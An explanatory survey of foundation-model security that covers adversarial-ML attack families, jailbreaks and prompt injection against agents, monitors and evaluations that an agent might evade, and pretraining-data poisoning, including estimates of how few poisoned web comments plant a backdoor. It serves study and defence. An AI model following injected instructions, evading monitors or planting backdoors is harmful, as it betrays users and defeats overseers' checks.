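# How foundation models change AI security, and what the systems that keep them aligned must withstand

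## Foundation models, adversarial machine learning and alignment infrastructure

A foundation model is a large model that a developer pretrains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, and chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and becomes useful when somebody builds on it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. It predates foundation models and developed through work on spam filters and image classifiers. Alignment infrastructure is the data, grading models, classifiers, monitors, tests, access controls and procedures that a developer uses to make a model behave as intended and keep it that way. The three subjects are connected because an adversary who wants a model to misbehave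 can target the model directly or any part of its alignment infrastructure.

### From web text to an agent

A foundation model's training data starts as articles, forum posts and code that people wrote for other reasons and that ended up on the web. A developer, or a company that supplies developers, collects this material, and a filtering step removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted content. Bommasani and colleagues divide the whole process into data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment, and they note that a different organisation may carry out each stage. This is a security problem because each organisation then depends on work it did not do and may be unable to inspect.

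Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion of them. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it will continue a harmful document as readily as a helpful one.

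Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. People then compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, the developer can reward success directly.

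Suppose an insurance company now wants the model to answer its customers. The company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, perhaps a few thousand of the company's old letters. Often the developer keeps the weights and the company sends its data to a fine-tuning service. If the developer has published the weights, the model is an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and alter it without asking permission.

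As a chatbot, the insurer's model reads the company's standing instructions and the customer's messages, and writes replies. A customer might try a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The company may also connect the model to its inbox, policy database and payment system, which makes the model an agent. It reads something and picks an action, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. Much of what the model reads now comes from strangers. A claim letter could contain a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that a model reads and follows as if its user had given them. The inbox is now part of the attack surface, all the points at which an adversary can influence a system or take something from it.

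### Four families of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and excludes attacks on the surrounding computers, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity. A spam filter can illustrate all the attacks it covers. The filter learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, scores each new message, and blocks those that score too high.

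Evasion happens after training. The attacker changes the message rather than the filter, for instance by adding ordinary words until the score drops. Researchers had shown by 2004 that this worked against simple filters. With images, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign a picture to any class the attacker chooses. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

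Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. In an attack published in 2008, the attacker sends spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail. The spam filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks real messages until its owner stops using it. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find this backdoor because their images don't contain the patch.

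Privacy attacks recover information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set. The simplest method relies on training reducing a model's errors specifically on the examples it uses. If an e-mail filter is unusually confident about a private e-mail, that e-mail was probably among its training examples. For a model that a hospital trained on patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Against models that generate text, an attacker may be able to extract passages of the training data word for word.

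In model extraction, an attacker copies the model itself. The attacker sends many messages to the filter, records the verdicts, and trains a new filter on the pairs. The attacker generally cannot recover the original exactly, but a copy that agrees with it most of the time is usually enough. There is good reason to separate extraction from privacy attacks, where Vassilev and colleagues place it, because it needs a different defence. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's behaviour can depend on any one training record, does not guarantee any protection against copying the model.

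One type of attack can also help another. Researchers evaded the e-mail filter of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of it and using what they learned from the imitation against the original. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) is a survey organized around such links. It sorts attacks by whether they run from data to model, model to data, data to data or model to model. In some of the studies it covers, poisoning makes a model leak more about who was in its training set. But one attack does not always help another. In one study, a backdoor made the model harder to extract.

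Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Vassilev and colleagues' classification, white-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data, black-box attackers can at most send queries and see the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. By that definition, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model is usually gray-box, because they have every parameter and lack only the training data.

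The attacker may also know about the defence and design an attack with that knowledge, which is called an adaptive attack. One research group used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 published defences, and two researchers had earlier bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Most of those defences had appeared to work against the attacks their inventors tried.

The usual measure, the attack success rate, can mislead because it may mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds at least once. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success and the attacker gets 20 attempts per case, the rate is 10% by the first definition and about 88% by the second.

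### The robust training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average error on typical inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the evading attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input such as an image, and y for its correct label. The pair comes from 𝒟, the distribution of data the model will meet, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε says that its size may not exceed a budget ε. If size means the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.03 lets the attacker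 shift every pixel by up to 3% of the range. (The original formula has a general set of allowed perturbations, of which this is the commonest case.)

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to a given image that does the most damage for a given model. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters so that even that change does little damage. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images and moves each one a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back whenever it exceeds the permitted change. It then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels.

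If the worst-case loss is small, no allowed perturbation fools the model, including those nobody has thought of yet. That is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks, but the program only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around an image and kept finding about equally bad perturbations, which suggests, but does not prove, that attacks of the same general type would not do much better. Their models, now outdated, kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

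Eight years later, Vassilev and colleagues still listed adversarial training as one of three defences against evasion that had proven resilient. The others are randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely answer over many noisy versions of an input, and formal verification, an attempt to prove that no change within the budget can alter the answer. All three reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. The formula is hard to apply to language models because text has no obvious ε and an open-ended request has no single correct y, but the idea of training and testing against the worst permitted input still applies.

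### The parts of alignment infrastructure

The formula does not cover where the correct answers come from, who guards the parameters, or what happens when the defence fails. For a foundation model, the alignment infrastructure is responsible for all three.

| Part | What it does | What an adversary could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the text, code and images for pretraining and the example answers for post-training and fine-tuning | Plant material that teaches a bad habit or a backdoor |
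| Preference data | Records which of two answers a person, or another model, judged better | Submit dishonest judgements |
| Reward models | Score answers during post-training, so that people need not read every one | Corrupt the scores, and with them what the main model learns |
| Safety classifiers | Screen inputs or outputs for forbidden content | Disguise the content |
| Monitors | Check a deployed model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raise an alarm | Hide an action among normal ones, or influence the monitor |
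| Evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, often in simulated environments where an agent can act | Leak or rig the tests, or escape from the test environment |
| Weight storage | Keeps the parameters secret and unaltered | Steal or modify them |
| Access control | Limits who can query or fine-tune the model, and which tools an agent can use | Borrow someone's permissions, or the agent's |
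| Incident response | Contains a failure, withdraws access, restores an earlier version and informs those affected | Act faster than the response, or destroy the records it needs |

Several rows describe helper models, which train, grade, filter or check another model. They include reward models, safety classifiers, many monitors, and the models that mark answers in evaluations. Because a helper is itself a machine learning model, all four families of attack apply to it. A model in training can also learn to exploit the helper's mistakes without an attacker.

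Helper models also make it harder to estimate how much protection several safeguards provide together. If a filter and a monitor each miss one bad request in ten, both will miss the same request one time in a hundred, but only if their misses are independent. They may not be if the developer builds both from the same foundation model. Both could then fail at once for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. Developers increasingly write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, they have to explain why the safeguards would not all fail together.

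### Safety and security

Suppose the insurer's agent pays the same claim twice, either because it misread a date or because the claimant hid an instruction in the letter. The insurer loses the same amount either way, but people usually call the first a safety failure, meaning harm that arises without an adversary, and the second a security failure, meaning harm that an adversary causes.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security mainly by what is being protected, and secondarily by whether there is an adversary. Safety work protects the world from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile people. This distinction usually agrees with one based on the presence of an adversary, but it handles some cases better. If a thief copies a model's weights and has not yet used them, security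 has failed even though nobody outside the company has been harmed.

Accidents, unlike attacks, happen at reasonably stable rates. If one letter in a million confuses the agent and the insurer handles ten million a year, the insurer should expect about ten mistakes and can budget for them. But an attacker who finds out what confuses the agent will send that letter every time, which makes the one-in-a-million figure useless. Qi and colleagues connect this to how developers train refusals. Testers write a large collection of harmful requests (part of red-teaming), and fine-tuning makes the model less likely to comply with them. This lowers an average over a fixed set of requests, and that average includes no maximum over what an attacker might send. The training therefore reduces harm from ordinary users but gives little assurance against someone who searches for a request outside the set.

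The same safeguard can therefore deserve two grades, and Qi and colleagues object to using either one in place of both. They apply this to a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics had pointed out that the dangerous advice a jailbroken model gives tends to be naive and impractical, and questioned whether it was worth worrying about. From a security standpoint, a jailbreak matters because it breaks a guardrail the developer meant the system to have. This argument assumes that the models behind the guardrails will become more dangerous, but it seems sensible to learn how guardrails break before much depends on them.

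They also think developers had neglected security. In one 2023 technical report on a large language model, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on the model. A word count is crude evidence, particularly when some researchers use "safety" to cover both. Their worry about vocabulary has better support in the nuclear field, where American negotiators treated safety and security as separate subjects while Chinese and Russian each have a single word for the two.

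Alignment work needs both to train models to behave well and to protect them from attackers. A model that behaves well with ordinary users is still unsafe if a stranger can retrain it or persuade it to ignore its training. Securing the weights doesn't fix a model that learned the wrong thing. The two aims can also conflict. Adversarial training improves worst-case performance but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a system that reads medical scans would make more mistakes on patients even when nobody is attacking it.

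## What changes when many applications share one general model

A company that trains its own spam filter has its own data, parameters and mistakes. Companies that build on the same foundation model start from the same parameters, so any weakness in those parameters can appear in every product. Bommasani and colleagues call this trend homogenization. Machine learning applications had long shared learning algorithms, and from about 2010 they shared network designs too. With foundation models, they also share the trained model itself. By 2021, developers were adapting almost every leading language system from one of a few models.

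### Inherited weaknesses

Bommasani and colleagues compare a foundation model to an operating system, which attackers study closely because so many programs run on it. The model can become a single point of failure. Someone who poisons its training data may affect every application built on it, and if the model has memorised private text, every application might leak that text. Copying is also easier when the base model's parameters are public, because a thief who wants an insurer's adapted version only has to work out what the insurer changed.

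The same comparison also supports a more hopeful view. The maker of an operating system can spend far more on security than any company that uses it, and all of those companies benefit. The developer of a foundation model could likewise improve the security of the applications built on it, making the model what Bommasani and colleagues call a security choke point. They cite evidence that an image model trained to resist adversarial examples can remain resistant after being adapted to another task.

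In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt doubted that flaws in a shared model would be fixed quickly. He argued that homogenization adds inertia because a base model trained on a huge amount of text and images is hard to change. Even known faults, such as harmful stereotypes, had persisted. He estimated that a new capability takes six months to five years to go from first signs to widespread use, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. His argument is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it or add a filter and update all customers at once, although a filter doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

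*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a weakness applications inherit from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP's vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers that represent what each patch of the picture shows, and many developers use it to process images in larger systems. The attacker in the study had only a public copy of the encoder and could not query the target systems or see their parameters. A program altered each image until the encoder represented its patches very differently, but it changed no colour value by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which a person would not notice.

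The altered images damaged 20 systems across four tasks. The score of one system that labels every region of a picture fell from 54 to 6. Object detectors kept an average of 29% of their normal performance on the kinds of object they had trained on, and 14% on new kinds, where they depend more on what CLIP learned. Systems that answer questions about pictures kept 67%, perhaps because they can often guess the answer from the wording of the question.

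The attack's transfer between systems seems to depend partly on CLIP's pretraining, not just on ordinary similarity between image models. When Hu and colleagues built the attack from encoders of the same design that other developers had trained to classify images, it transferred much less well. The attack also worked on systems whose encoders had a different design from the attacker's. In one example, most of the systems reported a person who was not in the picture. An engineer checking one of those systems against another would have seen them agree on the mistake. The experiments show that an attacker can prepare an attack on products he has never used, but they covered only one family of encoders, now dated, and the attacker made the answers wrong without choosing what they would be.

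### Problems that lose their definition

In the CLIP experiment, everyone could agree on what counted as an attack and whether it had worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this agreement is largely missing for language models. They point out that researchers spent a decade on a toy problem, defending against tiny changes to images, and still haven't solved it.

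A limit of 8/255 on changes to each colour value is a workable rule because every image within it looks like the original. If the original shows a cat, the correct answer for all of them is "cat". A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, which gives roughly 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ images. There are far fewer prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰, but they are harder to cover with such a rule because no single answer is right for all of them. They include cake recipes, insurance questions and requests for help with a crime. The attacker can also use more than 20 tokens.

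It has also become harder to say whether an attack succeeded. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and non-experts may be unable to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. The same problem affects attacks that try to reveal what a model was trained on. A model might know the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and fan discussions without having trained on the book, so it is no longer clear what an attacker would prove by showing that the model knows the story.

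The inner maximum in the robust training formula is hard to compute without a boundary and a clear measure of success. An image attacker can calculate which small change to each pixel will raise the loss, but text comes in separate tokens, with no small step from one to the next. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automated search at finding worst-case inputs for language models. This hurts defenders most, because they cannot train against the worst permitted input if no program can find it. Instead, they train against known attacks or add filters, and neither gives the kind of guarantee that randomized smoothing can give for images.

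Evaluation also introduces errors. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each attack worked. Rando and colleagues give three reasons to distrust these judges. Many count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model. Finally, the evaluation becomes circular when a defence resembles the judge that grades it.

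Suppose a set of attacks draws 100 harmful replies from an undefended model, and the judge model used to score the replies misses 20 of them. If a developer uses the same judge as an output filter, it blocks 80 replies and passes the other 20. When a researcher then scores those 20 with the judge, it labels them harmless again, so the reported attack success rate is zero even though 20 harmful replies reached the user. A separate judge that also missed a fifth of harmful replies, but whose errors were independent of the filter's, would have caught about 16 of the 20. Real filters and judges are seldom identical, but two that share a base model or training data could produce a weaker version of the same error.

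Developers update commercial models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an attack after three months and sees it fail can't tell whether the model became more robust or the developer blocked only that attack.

Rando and colleagues include several objections to their own view. One is that researchers may be having more trouble because they have moved from a toy problem to the real one. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context, though a person can break a harmful request into innocent questions. The first objection seems right, but researchers can work on the right problem and still have no reliable way to tell whether they are making progress. Newer models that resist ordinary attacks better may be no safer in the worst case. Rando and colleagues recommend keeping some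 well-defined problems alongside the realistic ones so that researchers can measure progress on at least some of their work.

### Attackers who change the model, and outputs that act

In older research, the strongest attacker knew every parameter of a classifier but could not change any. Letting the attacker retrain it would have been pointless, since anyone can break a classifier that way, and a broken spam filter is useless to someone who steals it. A general model is different because it contains knowledge that the attacker may want. Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker need not preserve the model's other abilities, as long as it still gives that information. The developer may also not know everything the model can do. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP ruled out face recognition, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the model had learned detailed facial features and could be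 used for it.

Some researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Testing such a model is harder than testing an image classifier. The tester must search over changes to the model's parameters, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as an input, and must also choose how long to train and at what learning rate. If the fine-tuning fails to make the model harmful, the model may be resistant, or the tester may have chosen poor training settings.

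A wrong label also does nothing until someone relies on it, but by the time anyone notices a mistake by the insurer's agent, the payment may have left the account. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare such an agent to a self-driving car, with the added difficulty that strangers write some of what the agent reads. They cite a 2024 demonstration in which text in a public Slack channel led Slack's AI assistant to expose confidential data from private channels.

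An attack's success is easier to measure when the model takes actions. Whether the agent sent the money is a matter of fact, so a researcher can check it without using a model as judge. Testing the agent does, however, require a realistic inbox, a payment system and other tools. Rando and colleagues note that many studies simulate these and then use a language model as judge anyway.

### Does scale bring robustness?

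Larger models do better at almost everything, but greater skill does not guarantee that they are harder to fool. Superhuman Go programs, for example, can lose to weak opponents. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how a model's size affects its resistance to attack. They used ten models from the Pythia family, the largest about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They adapted these models to classify text, for instance to decide whether an e-mail was spam or a film review was positive. They then attacked the models in three ways and counted how many correct answers became wrong. In one further task, they tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

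Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. One attack succeeded on film reviews almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When models had to judge which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused more reliably under attack, but they had been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think that explains the trend.

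Adversarial training helped far more reliably. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach that level. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the input to just before the end. When the attacker moved the text to the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

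Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides buy more computers. For a fixed model size, they plotted the computation that an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation that the defender has spent on adversarial training. The points follow roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s<1 .$$

If *s* were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled their spending would only force the attacker to double theirs, so the attacker would gain whenever both doubled their spending. Larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour, and if that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it.

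That would be a long extrapolation from spam filters of at most 12 billion parameters. The slope also leaves out how often each side has to do its work. A developer does adversarial training once, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a new attack for every input. If an attack can be reused, as the CLIP images could against many systems, the attacker also does the work only once, and the comparison looks worse for the defender.

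A model can also use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which have since been superseded. Without adversarially training the models, they varied the amount of reasoning and the strength of the attack, and measured how often the attacker got the answer he wanted.

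Some tasks had one indisputable answer. In one, the model solved an arithmetic problem while an attacker used text in the prompt to try to make it give a particular wrong number. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The rate sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model needs a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

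More reasoning made little difference on requests for harmful information when the attacker could rephrase after each failure. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and the model gave an answer that its rules allowed, but the grader still counted the answer as relevant to the original request. This is the problem with definitions that Rando and colleagues describe. The result therefore tells us little about whether reasoning helps, since more reasoning can improve how a model applies a rule without settling what an unclear rule means.

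Tests with human attackers give a better idea of the practical benefit. Zaremba and colleagues had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

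The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. That is a real improvement against casual misuse but a small one against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once about 99% of the time at the lowest level and about 90% at the highest.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same pattern in twelve open reasoning models. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest limit and about 75% at the longest. The prompts had told it to ignore planted instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped it follow the prompts. Refusal rates for harmful requests stayed roughly flat, at around 70% in one model.

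These gains assume that nobody but the developer sees the reasoning. If each token of reasoning has at least a small probability *p* of revealing something the attacker wants, the probability that a chain of *L* tokens reveals it at least once is

$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^{L}.$$

If *p* is one in ten thousand, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Scoring the reasoning overstates the danger if only the final answer can do harm. But the reasoning can also do harm when it contains a secret or when the model uses tools while reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from users does not remove the whole problem.

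The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on what the model perceives. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes tests of an image-reading model with a 20-billion-parameter language model behind its vision encoder. More reasoning added little robustness to attacks on the images, but it added a good deal after the researchers trained the encoder to resist such attacks. Their explanation is that reasoning helps when the attacked input still resembles something the model learned from. For a product built on a fragile shared encoder, this suggests that the encoder needs repair before longer reasoning helps much. The result is also some evidence for the choke point, since repairing one component benefited the whole system.

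### The argument that security is impossible

These measurements do not show whether a large model could ever be secure. In *SoK*, a survey of theoretical results, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that a highly accurate foundation model probably cannot also be secure against poisoning and protect privacy. They base this argument on four features of how developers train such models.

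The first change is dependence on text that nobody has verified. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10¹³. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ in a decade. A developer who wants the most data will therefore use what people write online, including text from fake accounts. Developers still largely depend on unverified text, though its sources have shifted. Howe and colleagues note that larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training data. Strangers have less direct access to training data that models write, but those models learned from human text and could pass on some of its faults.

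El-Mhamdi and colleagues also assume that models are very large and fit their training data exactly. They cite a theorem that the error rate an attacker can force on a chosen input through targeted poisoning grows at least in proportion to *dm*/*n*, whatever the defence. Here *n* is the number of training examples, *m* is the number the attacker supplies, and *d* measures how many different patterns the model can fit. The attacker therefore needs on the order of *n*/*d* examples. If *d* is much larger than *n*, a single example might be enough.

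The largest version of Qwen2.5 is too small to have stored all its training data exactly, even with excellent compression, though it could certainly have memorised parts of it. According to published figures, it has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. The model takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the training text takes up about 72,000 gigabytes at around four bytes per token.

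This weakens the security conclusion less than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count each token, with its surrounding text, as one example. If the parameter count stands in for *d*, the attacker needs about 250 examples instead of one, which is still a tiny fraction of 18 trillion. The calculation is rough because it ignores an unknown constant, the theorem's *d* is not the parameter count and may be larger, and a worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary text. Only experiments can show how much poisoned data an attacker needs for a model of a given size.

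The other two features concern users and have not changed. First, different users finish the same sentence differently. For example, one may write that the greatest tennis player is Federer, and another that it is Djokovic. Second, each user supplies very little text compared with the size of the model. A training program therefore cannot easily distinguish a malicious contributor from an honest one with unusual opinions, and it cannot learn an individual's habits without learning something private.

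Both remain true of pretraining, but they matter less for a finished assistant than El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest. They treat accuracy mainly as success at predicting what users would write. Developers now spend much of post-training teaching the model to depart from what users would write, using tasks with checkable answers and written rules for its behavior. An attacker who changes how the model represents public opinion on tennis may not change how it handles an insurance claim. The argument still applies wherever post-training has not overwritten what the model learned from strangers, and a developer may not know where that is.

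Making models robust to hostile inputs has not always caused the expected loss of accuracy. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training usually left accuracy on ordinary text unchanged or improved it. Longer reasoning tends to improve both robustness and accuracy. Neither result contradicts the theorems of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, which deal with what an attacker can insert into the training data or extract from it.

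## Poisoned pretraining data

Whether an attacker can poison a foundation model through the web depends on how much planted text reaches the training set and how much is needed to change the model's behaviour. In early work on access, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could alter widely used datasets. Some were lists of web addresses whose content each developer downloaded later. If a listed site's domain name lapsed, a stranger could buy it and serve something else. Anyone can also edit Wikipedia. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite the 2023 estimate that an attacker could change up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which they put at about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

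Most training text comes from outside Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, a newer version of the Dolma dataset, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and examines a much broader route for poisoning, the comment sections of ordinary websites.

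### From a comment section to a training set

Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real sites. They took stored copies of pages from a late-2025 crawl and replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}\mid\text{posted}) \times P(\text{passes filters}\mid\text{extracted})$$

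With the measured values, this is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The last factor is the product of three filters. The calculation for a million crawled pages is as follows.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment is still there after a program strips menus and other clutter | 71.9% | 24,400 |
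| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| A classifier rates the page's quality high enough | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters remove about 95% of the pages that reach them, but they aren't designed to detect poison. They score whole pages, and a 37-word comment barely changes a long page's score. With poisoned comments, 5.5% of pages passed, compared with 7.2% with the original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Most pages therefore failed for reasons unrelated to the poison, such as being in another language. In one test, a page containing an absurd false claim about physics easily passed the quality classifier.

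The 0.13% is the probability for a randomly chosen page, and most pages have no comments. For a comment already posted, the probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. To place 250 documents in the training set, an attacker would have to cover about 190,000 crawled pages, but only about 6,500 of those have comment sections. A website operator or crawler trying to detect such a campaign would therefore be looking for thousands of comments rather than hundreds of thousands.

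Other simplifications make the estimate too high. The 3.4% includes pages where only registered users can comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 23% had a form that required no account. If attackers could use only those pages, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. A stored page also doesn't show whether a moderator or bot detector would have stopped the comment. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share, but an attacker would have to post on every page with comments in the archive to reach that total.

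The same method can also rule out a poisoning route. Graf and colleagues examined advertising networks, which place strangers' text on a huge number of pages. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages. Most slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills later. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in isolated frames. The networks built these frames for other reasons, but they also protect training data because text extraction does not read them. None of the readable text came from an advertiser.

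### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments had usually fixed the poisoned share of the training data, often at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which seems like a lot for an attacker to produce. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained all four sizes on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

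The planted behaviour was to produce random text after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged output. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

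The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The extra clean text did not weaken the backdoor. One plausible reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them hardly affects how the model responds to the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples.

This result matches the scaling in the theorem that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite, in which the attacker needs on the order of *n*/*d* examples. Souly and colleagues increased the training data *n* in proportion to the parameter count, so if that count stands in for *d*, the ratio stays the same as models grow. The amounts differ, since 420,000 tokens is far more than 20, but both the theorem and the experiment suggest that the sheer volume of training data won't protect a large model.

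Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The German backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Training the model to answer German questions in English almost eliminated the backdoor.

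That last test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to train against. Gibberish is also among the easiest behaviours to plant and measure. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, so their result shows how little poisoned data can affect a pretrained model, but not yet whether the effect would persist in a product released to customers.

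### Backdoors that reach a finished agent

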